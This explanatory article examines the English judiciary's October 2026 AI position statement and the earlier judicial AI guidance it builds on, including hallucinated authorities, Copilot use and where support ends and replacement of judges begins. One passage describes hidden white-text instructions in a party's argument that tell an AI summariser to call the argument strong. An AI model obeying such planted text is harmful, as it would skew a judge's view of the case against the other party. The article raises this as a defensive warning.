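# The English judiciary's October 2026 position statement on AI: support for judges, but no AI judges

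## What the statement is, who issued it and what force it has

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 9 October 2026. The statement takes about four minutes to read and covers how the judges of England and Wales will adopt AI in their work and who will oversee it. Its central commitment is that "AI will be adopted to support but not replace judicial decision-making", with strict safeguards and robust testing. For instance, a judge may use software to condense a thousand pages of evidence but must still decide who wins.

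Sir Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, issued the statement. The judiciary also has older AI guidance, last updated in October 2025, which advises individual judges and their staff, mostly on how a judge should use AI. The position statement is mostly about which AI tools the judiciary adopts as an institution, on what terms, and who is responsible for them.

### Generative AI, hallucination and Copilot

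Much of this concerns generative AI, software that produces text or other content in response to a typed request, or prompt. The kind that writes text usually relies on a large language model, which its makers train on enormous amounts of writing until it can predict which words are likely to come next. It then builds an answer piece by piece from such predictions. This makes it useful for shortening a witness statement or putting a legal letter into plain English, but doesn't ensure that its answers are true. When asked for a precedent, it may produce a properly formatted case name, court and year for a case that never existed.

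This is usually called hallucination. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) defines hallucinations as incorrect or misleading results that AI models generate. The definition covers more than invented cases, but courts have complained about those most. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from lower tribunals, reported a considerable increase in fictitious authorities during 2025. (An authority is an earlier case or other legal source that a lawyer relies on.) It did so in a 2026 decision about false information that reached it through someone's use of AI. A judge who uses the same kind of software runs the same risk, except that the error may end up in a judgment.

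Judges already have one such tool. In the April 2025 edition of its AI guidance, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) introduced Copilot Chat, a private Microsoft chatbot that judges can use on their devices through eJudiciary, the judiciary's own online system. Privacy matters because judges' papers contain medical records, trade secrets and children's names, and the best-known chatbots are public services run by outside companies. When the judiciary updated the guidance that October, it reminded judges not to enter private information into public tools (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2025).

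### What the document contains

The judges open the statement by writing that AI has "potentially transformative implications for justice", and they call their approach "cautious but positive". Any use of AI for the judiciary must support the administration of justice, safeguard judicial independence and maintain public confidence. The statement covers the adoption, oversight and review of AI tools, whether judges use them or someone else does so on a judge's behalf.

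The position statement's scope is narrower than its title suggests. It is written for senior judges who work on AI adoption with the Judicial Office, whose officials support the judiciary; His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which runs the courts; and the Ministry of Justice. It covers training, pilots, governance, communications, transparency and any other arrangements that responsible adoption requires. The AI guidance applies much more widely, to all judicial office holders (judges, tribunal members and magistrates) for whom the Lady Chief Justice and the Senior President of Tribunals are responsible, and to their clerks, judicial assistants, legal advisers and other support staff. This difference is a little awkward, because some of the position statement's later requirements make sense only if every judge follows them.

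The first core principle ties all use of AI to the judiciary's overarching duty to protect the integrity of the administration of justice, a phrase that also appears in the AI guidance. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, a news report of 13 October 2026, the values at stake include independence, impartiality, fairness, confidentiality and security. The same report explains that "not replace" means AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion.

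The responsible judicial office holder must therefore review, verify and approve every AI output that goes into judicial work. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) quotes the statement as saying that the office holder "remains fully accountable". As worded, the rule has no exception for small jobs, so it covers a chronology or a transcript as much as a draft paragraph of a judgment.

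The judiciary has been piloting AI, starting with lower-risk work. Judges and staff have tried using it to summarise, transcribe and redact documents, rewrite text in accessible language, build chronologies, analyse documents, and help with administrative and leadership tasks. The pilots also tested how reliable the outputs were, how much human checking they needed and how the tools handled sensitive material. The judges write that "Lessons learnt from these pilots have shaped this statement", so the safeguards are based at least partly on experience.

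Only approved tools may be used for judicial purposes. An approved tool must keep its data in the UK, offer the level of data protection that large organisations buy, and have web access switched off. A central steering group, chaired by the lead judge for AI, assesses new products and new uses before they can go ahead and gives people a way to raise concerns. The Judicial College, the judiciary's training body, will continue to provide sessions, guidance and recorded materials. The judiciary undertakes to keep its approach under review as the technology changes and as pilots and daily use reveal new risks.

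### The offices behind it

The Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr of Walton-on-the-Hill, heads the judiciary of England and Wales. The Senior President of Tribunals leads the judges and members of the tribunals, which hear disputes in areas such as immigration, tax and social security. The Master of the Rolls is the second most senior judge in England and Wales, Head of Civil Justice and president of the Civil Division of the Court of Appeal (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Master of the Rolls announces forthcoming retirement from the judiciary*, 2026). All three are judges. The Ministry of Justice is a government department under a minister, the Lord Chancellor, and HMCTS is one of its agencies.

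Judges depend on the executive for much of their administration, staff and technology, and the executive has its own plans for AI. In an outline of its plans dated April, HMCTS (2026) says it is exploring AI for transcription support, case summarisation, search and anonymisation, and promises that AI will not replace people or judicial decisions. The Ministry of Justice's plans more directly involve judges' own work. It is to trial AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. The assistants would analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases that are ready for trial, Scottish Legal News reported in a separate article.

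The government is also a party to many cases, from immigration appeals to challenges against ministers' decisions. If a department chose the software that sums up the evidence for the judge, and alone set the terms of its use, a litigant against that department would have reason to object. Ministers accept the division of labour, at least in principle. The justice minister Baroness Levitt, asked about AI in the courts in December 2025, said that the independent judiciary has its own procedures and policies, in a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025). The position statement gives senior judges an agreed text to use in dealing with the department, which probably explains why its scope is so administrative.

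### Birss and his titles

Press coverage gives Birss several titles. He joined the Court of Appeal in 2021 and became lead judge for AI in 2023, according to Scottish Legal News' *New master of the rolls to give Glasgow lecture on AI*. He was deputy head of civil justice before he became Chancellor of the High Court. The Judicial Appointments Commission's *Senior judicial appointments* gives 1 November 2025 as the date he took office as Chancellor. He was president of the Business and Property Division when he issued the position statement, and he succeeded Sir Geoffrey Vos as Master of the Rolls at the start of November 2026. He has remained lead judge for AI throughout, and that is the role that connects him with the statement.

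The presidency of the Business and Property Division was eight days old when the position statement was published. The High Court, which hears the weightier civil cases, has three divisions, and until autumn 2026 its specialist business and property courts were split between two of them, Chancery and King's Bench. Ministers thought this made the system hard for users to navigate and led to overlapping governance, according to their statement to Parliament in Parallel Parliament's *High Court* (2026). To address this, the Lady Chief Justice and the Lord Chancellor announced on 2 June 2026, in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Lady Chief Justice and Lord Chancellor modernise the High Court*, that a single Business and Property Division would replace the Chancery Division and that the Chancellor of the High Court would become its president.

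A change of this sort needs an Order in Council, a legal instrument that the monarch makes on ministers' advice and that either House of Parliament can annul. Judging by its title and timing, the instrument was almost certainly UK Parliament's *Senior Courts (Transfer, Amendment and Consequential Provision) Order 2026* (2026), which became available on 15 July. The division took effect on 1 October 2026, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Chancery Division* page. Procedural amendments in the Ministry of Justice's *196th Update* replace references to the Chancellor of the High Court with "President of the Business and Property Division" in the affected provisions.

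### Legal force

The position statement is judicial policy. Parliament did not pass it, so it is not a statute, and it sets no precedent because it was not part of a court's judgment in a case.

The lead judge for AI issued the position statement, and the judiciary put it on its website under "Guidance & resources". It has no statutory basis comparable to that of a practice direction, one of the instructions that supplement the Civil Procedure Rules, the rulebook for civil cases. For example, the Master of the Rolls made the practice direction amendments in the 196th update under powers that the Lord Chief Justice had delegated to him under the Constitutional Reform Act 2005, and they needed the approval of a minister acting for the Lord Chancellor. The judiciary can revise the position statement without going to Parliament or a minister, which makes it easier to update for a technology that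 changes every few months, but also easier to weaken.

Birss now holds the office that makes civil practice directions, so he would be the natural person to turn part of the policy into binding procedure for the civil courts, if the judiciary wanted that and a minister agreed. This would be a slightly odd use of a practice direction, though, because practice directions mainly cover how parties and courts conduct a case and contain little about what software judges use.

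Even so, the statement often uses the word "must". Some of its force is practical, because judges reach Copilot Chat through the judiciary's own system, and a product that the steering group has turned down is unlikely to appear there. That does not stop a judge from using a chatbot on a personal phone. The statement also has force because of the standing of the senior judges behind it. Neither kind of force extends to the result of a case, because judicial independence protects judges from one another as well as from ministers. Birss could not, for example, use an AI policy to tell a district judge how to decide a claim.

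If a judge ignored the policy, pasted the case papers into a public chatbot and copied its answer into the judgment, the losing party could not win an appeal merely by pointing to the position statement. In a civil case, rule 52.21 of the Civil Procedure Rules requires the appellant to show that the decision was wrong, or that it was unjust because of a serious procedural or other irregularity. A judgment that rests on an invented case may well be wrong, unless real authorities lead to the same result. If the chatbot's reasoning replaced the judge's own, the appellant would have a good argument that this was a serious irregularity. Using the same chatbot only to tidy the grammar would also breach the policy, but an appeal on that basis would very probably fail. The tests differ elsewhere (the Court of Appeal quashes a Crown Court conviction if it is unsafe, and tribunal appeals generally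 require an error of law), but there too the appellant has to show a fault in the decision or the proceedings, and a breach of policy helps only so far as it points to one.

The other route is a complaint about the judge's conduct. The Lady Chief Justice and the Lord Chancellor share responsibility for judicial discipline, and the Judicial Conduct Investigations Office handles complaints on their behalf. Sanctions range from formal advice, through a warning and a reprimand, to removal from office, and none of them changes the result of the case. Legal Futures' *High Court judge reprimanded for judgment delays* (2026) describes a case unrelated to AI, in which a senior High Court judge received a reprimand for taking up to 13 months to hand down five judgments. A judge who fed confidential papers to a public chatbot could likewise face a complaint about how they had worked, even if the decision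 was sound. The position statement would probably carry more weight in a complaint than on appeal, since the judge could hardly claim not to have known what the judiciary expected.

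## How judicial guidance on AI developed from 2023 to 2026

The judiciary first published advice on AI for judges on 12 December 2023, about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then Birss had put an AI-generated paragraph in a judgment, and was probably the first senior judge to do so, according to Rozenberg in *Judging AI*. Litigants in person, who represent themselves, were using chatbots too. A tribunal had recently found that nine cases cited in one such litigant's tax appeal came from generative AI.

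A group of judges from across the courts and tribunals produced the advice, and the most senior judges endorsed it, according to Legal Futures' *Generative AI could be useful “secondary tool”, judges told*. They called it the first step in a larger programme of work, to be followed by a set of frequently asked questions. The judiciary replaced the text in April 2025 and again that October. Both revisions keep most of the original wording, and one of the most important changes is a single word.

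### December 2023: every AI tool is a risk

The first version, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2023), allowed judges to type into a public chatbot only what was already in the public domain. They had to assume that anything they typed would become public. The judiciary also told them to switch off chat history where they could, refuse phone app permissions, and report any accidental disclosure to their leadership judge and the Judicial Office. Because judges did not yet have an AI tool designed for the courts, they were to treat all AI tools, public or not, as capable of leaking whatever they entered.

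This version of the guidance said that nobody should use or rely on information from an AI tool without checking it. It warned about invented cases and other errors, though it did not use the word "hallucination", and added that the available models often drew heavily on American law.

The advice on bias was very short. It told judges that AI output inevitably reflects errors and biases in its training data, and that the Equal Treatment Bench Book, the judiciary's handbook on treating people fairly in court, might help. It did not explain how a judge might spot bias in a particular answer, which is much harder than checking whether a case exists. The April 2025 revision added only that "alignment strategies", meaning efforts to make a system follow ethical principles or an organisation's goals, might reduce the problem. The October 2025 version repeated April's section on bias word for word.

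Judges were personally responsible for material produced in their name. A judge who followed the guidance could use generative AI as a "potentially useful secondary tool" and did not generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. If clerks or assistants used AI for a judge, the judge was to discuss it with them and make sure they were managing the risks.

The same approach applied to lawyers. They had to ensure that what they put before the court was accurate, but did not normally have to mention AI if they had used it responsibly. A judge might need to remind them of their duty to be accurate and ask whether they had checked their citations. The guidance was more sympathetic to litigants in person, for whom a chatbot may be the only source of help and who rarely have the skills to check its answers. If a document looked AI-generated, the judge could ask whether AI had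 been used and what checks had been made. The warning signs included American spelling, unfamiliar cases and polished writing with obvious errors of substance. Judges also had to be alert to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings.

### April 2025: Copilot and the word "public"

On 14 April 2025 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) replaced the first version. The main addition was a section on Copilot Chat, which judges could open through Microsoft's Edge browser or the Microsoft 365 Copilot application. The judiciary assured judges that data they entered while signed in to eJudiciary would be secure and would not become public. The rest of the guidance also applied to Copilot, so judges still had to check its answers.

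In April 2025 the rule on confidentiality changed. Judges had been told in 2023 to treat "all AI tools" as capable of making their inputs public, and the new wording was "all public AI tools". This allowed judges, for the first time, to put confidential case papers into a suitable non-public AI system. The guidance on public chatbots became, if anything, stricter. It said that turning off chat history should keep a judge's data from being used for training and lead to its deletion after 30 days, but that judges should still assume they were disclosing whatever they entered.

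Other changes were smaller. The glossary grew from six terms to 13 and now defined hallucination, although the main text still did not use the word. The guidance now warned that a model's underlying data might contain misinformation or be selective or out of date. If a litigant in person seemed to have used a chatbot, the judge now had to tell them that they were responsible for what they put to the court. Previously the judge only had to ask what checks the litigant had made.

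All three versions of the guidance include the claim that public chatbots remember everything users enter and can draw on it to answer other people, which is at best an overstatement. After UK Human Rights Blog repeated the claim in December 2025, a technology expert passed on an objection from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which called it inaccurate for the major services. The blog's writer pointed out that the only way to check Claude's answer was to ask another chatbot. Claude's answer is weak evidence, but the guidance does seem to confuse training on users' conversations with looking up one user's question to answer another's. A company may train a later model on conversations, and that model might reproduce something from them, but it would not be looking them up. Birss was more careful in a speech of 22 April 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Legal professional privilege in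 the Age of AI* (2026), when he explained that a public system "would or could learn" from what people entered. The confidentiality rule is sensible either way, as Claude accepted, because a judge who pastes a medical report into a public chatbot has lost control of it.

### October 2025: judges must read the documents

In *Seven key insights*, the barrister Lee (2025) wondered in the summer of 2025 whether the judiciary would abandon its permissive approach after a run of cases with invented authorities. New South Wales, in Australia, had adopted tighter restrictions, though Vos, then Master of the Rolls, doubted that anyone could "turn back the tide". Lee hoped that England would not follow New South Wales, and it did not. The October 2025 revision of the guidance, which kept the title *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025),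 has more warnings than its predecessor but still permits judges to use AI and still does not normally require lawyers to disclose their use of it.

Its date is unclear. One copy from the judiciary's website has 8 October on the cover, while the copy in *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence*, from the immigration law information service EIN, has 31 October. The rules are the same in both.

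The most important addition is that judges "must always read the underlying documents" and that AI tools cannot replace their direct engagement with the evidence. Before this, a judge could in principle have checked a few passages of a summary and then worked from the summary alone. The new rule excludes that, which also limits how much time a summary can save. A judge might use one to navigate a large bundle of papers, or as a first draft of the background section of a judgment, but must still read the bundle. EIN summed up the rule as AI supporting, not replacing, direct engagement with the evidence, which is close to the formula the judiciary chose for its position statement a year later.

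The guidance also warned about white text, which a computer can detect but a human reader can't see, such as white letters on a white page. A party could hide an instruction in a written argument telling any AI system that summarises it to describe the argument as strong. A judge would not see the instruction, but one who had read the argument would have a fair chance of noticing that the summary was too favourable. The two additions therefore work well together, although the guidance did not explicitly connect them.

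The guidance used the word "hallucinate" in its main text for the first time and warned that even the sources an AI tool cites may be invented. It added that wrong answers "are not infrequent" and that the models' view of the law was often based on old law as well as American law. It also listed a new warning sign of AI use, which was a prompt or a chatbot's refusal left in the text by mistake.

In its announcement of the update, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary also claimed to have expanded on bias in training data and given further advice on confidentiality. This somewhat overstates the changes. The only new material that could count as addressing bias is the remark about old law. The announcement's two pieces of confidentiality advice, to keep private information out of public tools and to report accidental disclosures, date from 2023.

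The new version also dropped the separate section on security and moved what was left of it under personal responsibility. It no longer advised judges to use a work email address, or a paid AI subscription if they had one, and no longer warned them about companies that resell access to other firms' AI. Instead, it told them to make sure that a tool is secure before using it. This is harder to follow than the old advice, since few judges can inspect a software company's data handling.

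### Copilot after October 2025

The October guidance also drops the April section on Copilot and never mentions Copilot by name. A judge who read only the October guidance would learn that some tools are secure and others are not, but would not learn that their computer already had a secure one.

Judges still had access to Microsoft Copilot. On 20 November 2025 the justice minister Sarah Sackman told Parliament, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that they had secure versions of it and that its deployment had gone through a data protection impact assessment. In his April 2026 speech Birss confirmed that all judges in England and Wales could use it. He also mentioned a second secure system that HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice had built in-house, and a library of Copilot prompts for judges. The judiciary's announcement gave no reason for the omission. The aim may have been to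 keep the text from going out of date whenever a product changed. The April 2025 version still listed Google Bard among its examples of chatbots, more than a year after Google renamed it Gemini.

### Which tasks the judiciary recommends

The list of potentially useful tasks has hardly changed. All three versions include summarising large bodies of text, suggesting topics for presentations and doing administrative work. In 2023 the administrative work was writing emails and memoranda. The April 2025 revision added summarising and prioritising emails, as well as transcribing and summarising meetings. The October list is the same.

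All three versions advise against using AI for legal research and legal analysis. For research, they call AI a poor way to find new information that a judge can't verify independently, though it may remind a judge of something they would recognise as correct. Lee quotes Birss making the same point in June 2025 by comparing AI to an ordinary Google search, which is useful for finding something one has forgotten but unsafe for a question one can't answer. The October version added that judges should always check the final material against up-to-date, authoritative legal sources.

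The advice on analysis did not change. Each version of the guidance included the statement that "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". The chatbots of October 2025 were much more capable than those of December 2023, so the same statement was now a bolder claim, and the guidance contained no test results to support it. Even if it was right, it covered only public chatbots and left open what a judge might do with Copilot.

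Some judges were already doing more than the list suggests. In his April 2026 speech, Birss described asking Copilot to find internal inconsistencies in his finished judgments. He found it "remarkably effective", though he did not always agree with its suggestions. This is a fairly safe kind of analysis, because he has already reached his decision and can check each suggestion against his own text. He also reported that AI helped judges to anonymise judgments, sometimes by spotting details that could together identify someone. A part-time judge told Rozenberg that the eJudiciary version of Copilot was "not very adept" and was worse at finding sources of law than the big commercial models. These are individual experiences, but they suggest that the old division between useful and inadvisable tasks no longer closely matches what judges do.

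### What the position statement adds

In his April 2026 speech Birss reduced the guidance to three points: judges may decide for themselves whether to use AI, they take full responsibility for what goes out in their name, and they should use only systems they are sure are secure. The guidance can tell a judge whether to paste a witness statement into a chatbot. It is much less useful to an official who wants to introduce transcription software in every courtroom, because it contains no procedure for testing the software, no body to approve it and nobody to hear complaints about it. The position statement provides for these through the pilots, steering group and approved tools.

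| Document | Main readers | Main additions | Main removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI guidance, December 2023 | Judges and their staff | First common rules; treat all AI tools as capable of leaking data | None |
| AI guidance, April 2025 | Judges and their staff | Copilot Chat; tell litigants in person that they are responsible for their documents | Confidentiality warning about non-public tools |
| AI guidance, October 2025 | Judges and their staff | Read the underlying documents; beware of white text; make sure that a tool is secure | Copilot section; advice on paid subscriptions and work email |
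| Position statement, October 2026 | Senior judges and officials who work on AI adoption | Approved tools, central steering group, approval of every AI output | None; the October 2025 guidance remains in place |

Neither document governs how parties prepare their own papers. In June 2025, Birss mentioned separate work on possible rules for this. By November 2026 there was a report with recommendations on litigants in person, witness statements and expert evidence, according to *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026).

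### Whether the guidance and the statement overlap

In its position statement, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary fairly says that the statement "complements" the guidance. Its claim that the statement "does not overlap with" the guidance is not quite right, because both documents make judges responsible for AI output.

Suppose a judicial assistant asks Copilot for a chronology of a building dispute. Under the guidance, the judge should already have discussed the use of AI with the assistant, and someone must check the chronology before anyone relies on it, though the guidance does not specify who. The judge is responsible for whatever appears in the judgment. The position statement's rule on human review is stricter: the judge must approve the chronology personally, even if none of it appears in the judgment. The two rules overlap but are compatible, since a judge who follows the stricter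 one also satisfies the other.

The guidance and the position statement are harder to reconcile on which tools judges may use. The guidance includes much advice on using public chatbots safely, which implies that judges may sometimes use them. A judge who has forgotten the name of a well-known case could arguably comply with the guidance by asking ChatGPT, entering nothing confidential and checking the answer in a law report. But an ordinary ChatGPT account is not an approved tool under the position statement, and looking up a case for a judgment is surely a judicial purpose.

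The position statement is newer and more specific on this point, so a careful judge should follow it. But most judges are not its intended readers, and the guidance written for them still has the older, looser rule. The judiciary could fix this in the next revision by listing the approved tools, or at least telling judges where to find the list, and by stating that the advice on public chatbots does not apply to judicial work.

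## Where support ends and replacement begins

The position statement lets AI support judicial decisions but not replace them, so it matters what counts as replacing. Scottish Legal News reports four limits, each covering a different part of a judge's work. AI may not determine the outcome of a case, and it may not displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. This is a journalist's summary, so the statement's exact wording may differ.

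### The four limits

The outcome is the result of the case, such as who wins and how much they get, or whether a defendant is guilty. Suppose a builder sues a homeowner who won't pay the £8,000 price of a kitchen because the stone worktops cracked. If software read the papers and its answer became the court's order, AI would have determined the outcome.

The judge reaches a result by reasoning from the facts and the law. If the builder's contract said that the homeowner accepts "natural variation" in the stone, the judge would have to decide whether that covers cracks. If the judge had a hunch that the homeowner should win, asked a chatbot for reasons and pasted them into the judgment, the judge would have chosen the outcome without doing the reasoning.

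Assessing evidence means deciding what happened and whom to believe. If a cyclist says the traffic light was red and the driver who hit him says it was green, the judge has to weigh their accounts against each other and any other evidence, such as camera footage. A tool that scored each witness's credibility would replace this assessment if the judge simply adopted its scores.

Discretion is a choice that the law leaves to the judge. A Crown Court judge who has decided on 18 months in prison for a thief can usually either jail him immediately or suspend the sentence, which spares him prison if he stays out of trouble. Two sensible judges might choose differently without either being wrong. A judge who left the choice to software would not be exercising discretion.

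If the rule covered only outcomes, a judge could leave nearly all the thinking to software and still comply by making the final choice. The wider rule forbids this, but "displace" is vague. A judge who thinks hard about an AI system's suggestion before agreeing with it has probably kept control of the reasoning. A judge who would have agreed with any suggestion has not, but the two might write identical judgments, so nobody else could tell which had broken the rule.

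In Australia, the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* contains a recommendation to ban AI for judicial decision-making but not for "supportive uses", which leaves much the same uncertainty about where support ends. Quebec's courts were more specific. They adopted ten pages of guidelines after a newspaper reported in March 2026 that a judge's decision referred to fake case law, according to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* by the Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee (2026). Judges there may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to do administrative work, and to find information in a specified set of sources. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence or credibility, reason about the law, determine the outcome or draft their reasons.

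Quebec's approach is easier to follow, because judges know whether software drafted a paragraph but may not know whether it replaced their reasoning. It is also more restrictive, since a ban on using AI to analyse facts might well rule out some of the document analysis that English judges have been piloting.

### The uses Birss described

In his speech of 22 April 2026, which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published, Birss gave four examples of how judges were using AI or hoped to use it. All four seem to fit the limits in the position statement, which came almost six months later.

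The judiciary was working with HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice on an in-house transcription tool, which Birss thought could make a big difference in every court and tribunal. Such a tool has to reproduce what people said, without choosing what matters or whom to believe. It can still make a serious mistake, such as turning "I didn't see him" into "I did see him", but human transcribers also make this kind of mistake in the record, and people who were at the hearing can challenge it.

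Another example is anonymisation, which lets courts publish judgments about, for example, a child in care. The New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) also reported that the judge writes the judgment in the normal way and the software then suggests what to remove. Some details may identify a family only in combination, such as a mother's job, the name of her village and her son's rare illness. The judge has already decided the case by this stage and can accept or reject each suggestion. Anonymisation still involves some discretion, because removing too much makes a judgment less useful to the public, but the judge exercises it.

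In another example, Birss uses Copilot to check his finished judgments for inconsistencies, which has led him to clarify some of his wording. "It's not judging the case, but it is helping me," he said in May, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026).

The check could still affect the outcome, because an English judge can change their mind until the court seals the order. If Copilot flagged that the judge had found a witness unreliable in one paragraph but relied on her evidence in a later one, the judge might have to reconsider who should win. This would still be support if the judge went back to the evidence, but not if the judge just accepted whichever correction the software proposed.

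Birss's last example is administration. Leadership judges, who help to run the courts as well as hearing cases, have a version of Copilot that can search their emails and files, so Birss no longer has to do word searches. Finding an old email about a training day doesn't involve deciding anything about a case.

A part-time judge told Rozenberg about asking large language models for feedback on the bias, tone and readability of all their published judgments. This is even further from replacement than Birss's consistency check, since the cases are over. The feedback may affect how the judge writes in future, as a frank colleague's comments might.

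Most of these uses are safe largely because the judge decides first and the software works on the judge's text afterwards. Birss told his audience in May that he did not know of any judge who used AI to write entire judgments, and Law360 reported that he hinted this would go too far. It is harder to say what a judge may do with AI before reaching a decision.

### A tax judge's use of summaries

Judge Christopher McNall used AI at this earlier stage in the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), eleven appeals against capital gains tax bills with about £15 million at stake before interest. The tax planning involved trusts resident for part of the year in New Zealand or Mauritius. The taxpayers wanted HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, to disclose five categories of documents that might help show whether anyone had made a valid claim for tax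 relief and whether HMRC was still entitled to deny it.

HMRC replied that it had already reviewed nine boxes of papers and disclosed 417 documents. It called some of the requests a "fishing expedition". McNall was not satisfied with HMRC's search. The taxpayers had eight documents for 2002 that were not on HMRC's list, and letters from 2009 and 2011 that seemed inconsistent with HMRC's case as the taxpayers described it.

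On 22 August 2025 McNall allowed the application in part. HMRC had to search again for tax returns and certain forms, and to disclose its correspondence with the taxpayers, their advisers and their trustees, though on a narrower range of subjects than requested. It had to include documents that damaged its own case, which the tribunal's usual rule does not require. He refused to order disclosure of HMRC's internal documents and its exchanges with foreign tax authorities, partly because he doubted their relevance and partly because dealings between states are confidential.

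At the end of the decision, the judge wrote, "I have used AI in the production of this decision." He had used it mainly to summarise the documents, and his explanation indicates that the tool was Copilot Chat. He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research. In *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, the barrister McGurk found this postscript more remarkable than the ruling on disclosure.

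McNall's first justification was that he was deciding a separate procedural question on written submissions, with no hearing, no witness evidence and no need to decide whether anyone was honest. He also cited a June 2024 practice direction in which the Senior President of Tribunals had encouraged the use of "any tools and techniques" that help to produce decisions swiftly. The Upper Tribunal had recently endorsed the practice direction in another tax case, *Medpro Healthcare v HMRC*.

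He was less accurate in writing that the April 2025 AI guidance "mandated" the use of Copilot Chat. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's text only "introduces" the tool. The difference matters a little because a judge who must use a tool has less to justify than one who chooses to.

McNall's last argument was about responsibility. Under *Medpro*, it must be clear from a fair reading of a decision that the judge has brought independent judgment to the issues. He wrote that his name was on the decision and that the evaluation, the weighing of the arguments and the framing of the order had been "entirely mine".

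The rest of the decision is consistent with this. He rejected parts of both sides' cases, took what he called "a middle course", and told HMRC that an assertion about papers being moved between offices was not evidence. If his account is right, he stayed within all four limits, because the software didn't choose the order or supply his reasons for it. He didn't explain how he had checked the summaries, so readers can't verify that he did.

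Norton Rose Fulbright's *The use of AI in legal judgments* (2025) calls the case an interesting example of the approach judges may take. The example is helpful, but a First-tier Tribunal decision does not bind other judges, and McNall picked an easy case in which nobody's credibility was in issue. A judge who used AI to summarise the evidence of two parents accusing each other of violence could not rely on most of McNall's justification.

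### Eight test cases

The table applies the limits that Scottish Legal News reported to eight uses of AI, starting with those furthest from the decision. It assumes the judge uses an approved tool and properly reviews its output.

| Use of AI | Do the four limits permit it? |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a hearing | Yes |
| Building a chronology | Yes |
| Summarising witness evidence | Yes as an aid, but it is unclear how far the judge may rely on it |
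| Listing the issues | Probably, if the judge reconsiders the list |
| Drafting reasons after the judge has decided | Unclear |
| Drafting reasons before the judge has decided | Probably not |
| Suggesting a sentence or a sum of money | Unclear, but not if the judge simply adopts it |
| Issuing a default judgment | Unclear |

The judiciary has piloted transcription, chronologies and summaries, so it evidently counts at least some versions of them as support. Even writing a chronology means choosing which events to include. In the kitchen dispute, a chronology that started when the homeowner stopped paying would give a different impression from one that started when the first crack appeared. But a chronology is short, and a judge who knows the documents can easily add a missing date.

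A list of issues matters because it sets out the questions the judge will answer. If the builder had also promised to replace any faulty stone free of charge, and the software left this promise off the list, the judge might decide every listed issue correctly and still reach the wrong result. In larger civil cases the parties usually propose or agree the list themselves, which gives them a chance to notice what is missing, a chance that a litigant in person may not have. The reported limits don't mention lists of issues, but working out what a case is about is surely part of judicial reasoning, so the judge should at least check the list against each side's case.

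Now suppose the judge has decided that the homeowner wins because the builder used the wrong adhesive, and asks Copilot to turn a page of notes into a judgment. The judge chose the outcome, but whether the reasoning is also the judge's depends on how much Copilot has to add. If the notes already answer each of the builder's arguments, Copilot does little more than write them out neatly. If the notes don't mention the "natural variation" term and Copilot supplies a good answer to it, part of the reasoning came from Copilot.

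Quebec's guidelines forbid this use in either order. The English limits, as reported, do not mention drafting, and Birss's own AI-generated paragraph suggests that he does not think a judge must write every sentence. One argument for a stricter rule is that judges sometimes find, when writing out a decision, that the reasons don't support it, and have to think again. A language model can produce plausible reasons for almost any result, so a judge who relied on one might not notice the problem.

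Asking for a draft before deciding is much harder to defend. If the draft says who wins and why, the judge has to reason away from that outcome instead of starting fresh. A conscientious judge could still read everything and reject the draft, and in that case AI would not have determined the outcome. But a judge who mostly edits the draft has let software do the reasoning. Asking for two drafts, one in favour of each side, would partly solve this, because it would be more like reading opposing barristers' arguments.

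English courts have dealt with judges who took their reasons from someone else. In *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013) the trial judge built his judgment largely out of the winning side's closing submissions. The Court of Appeal criticised him strongly but dismissed the appeal, because it was satisfied that he had considered the issues for himself. It could compare the judgment with the submissions to see what he had copied and added. If a judge copies from a chatbot and nobody keeps the output, an appeal court cannot make that comparison. The test in *Medpro* would also be less useful, since a chatbot can write a decision that reads as if a judge had thought about it independently.

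Suggested numbers share a single row in the table, but they involve different amounts of discretion. Calculating interest on a debt at a fixed rate is arithmetic. Guidelines on sentencing and injury compensation give judges ranges, and a tool that found the right range would mostly save time. Choosing 18 months within a range of one to two years requires discretion. People tend to stay close to the first number they see, even when they know it is unreliable, so a suggested figure may influence a judge who does not adopt it. Claimants already propose figures, but the other side can see these and argue for less.

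Default judgments are the oddest case. If the builder claims £8,000 and the homeowner doesn't respond in time, the builder can ask for judgment without a trial. For a fixed sum, this is an administrative step, and no judge normally considers who is right. Software that checked the deadline and issued the judgment would therefore determine the outcome, because the homeowner would then owe £8,000, but it would not replace a judge's decision.

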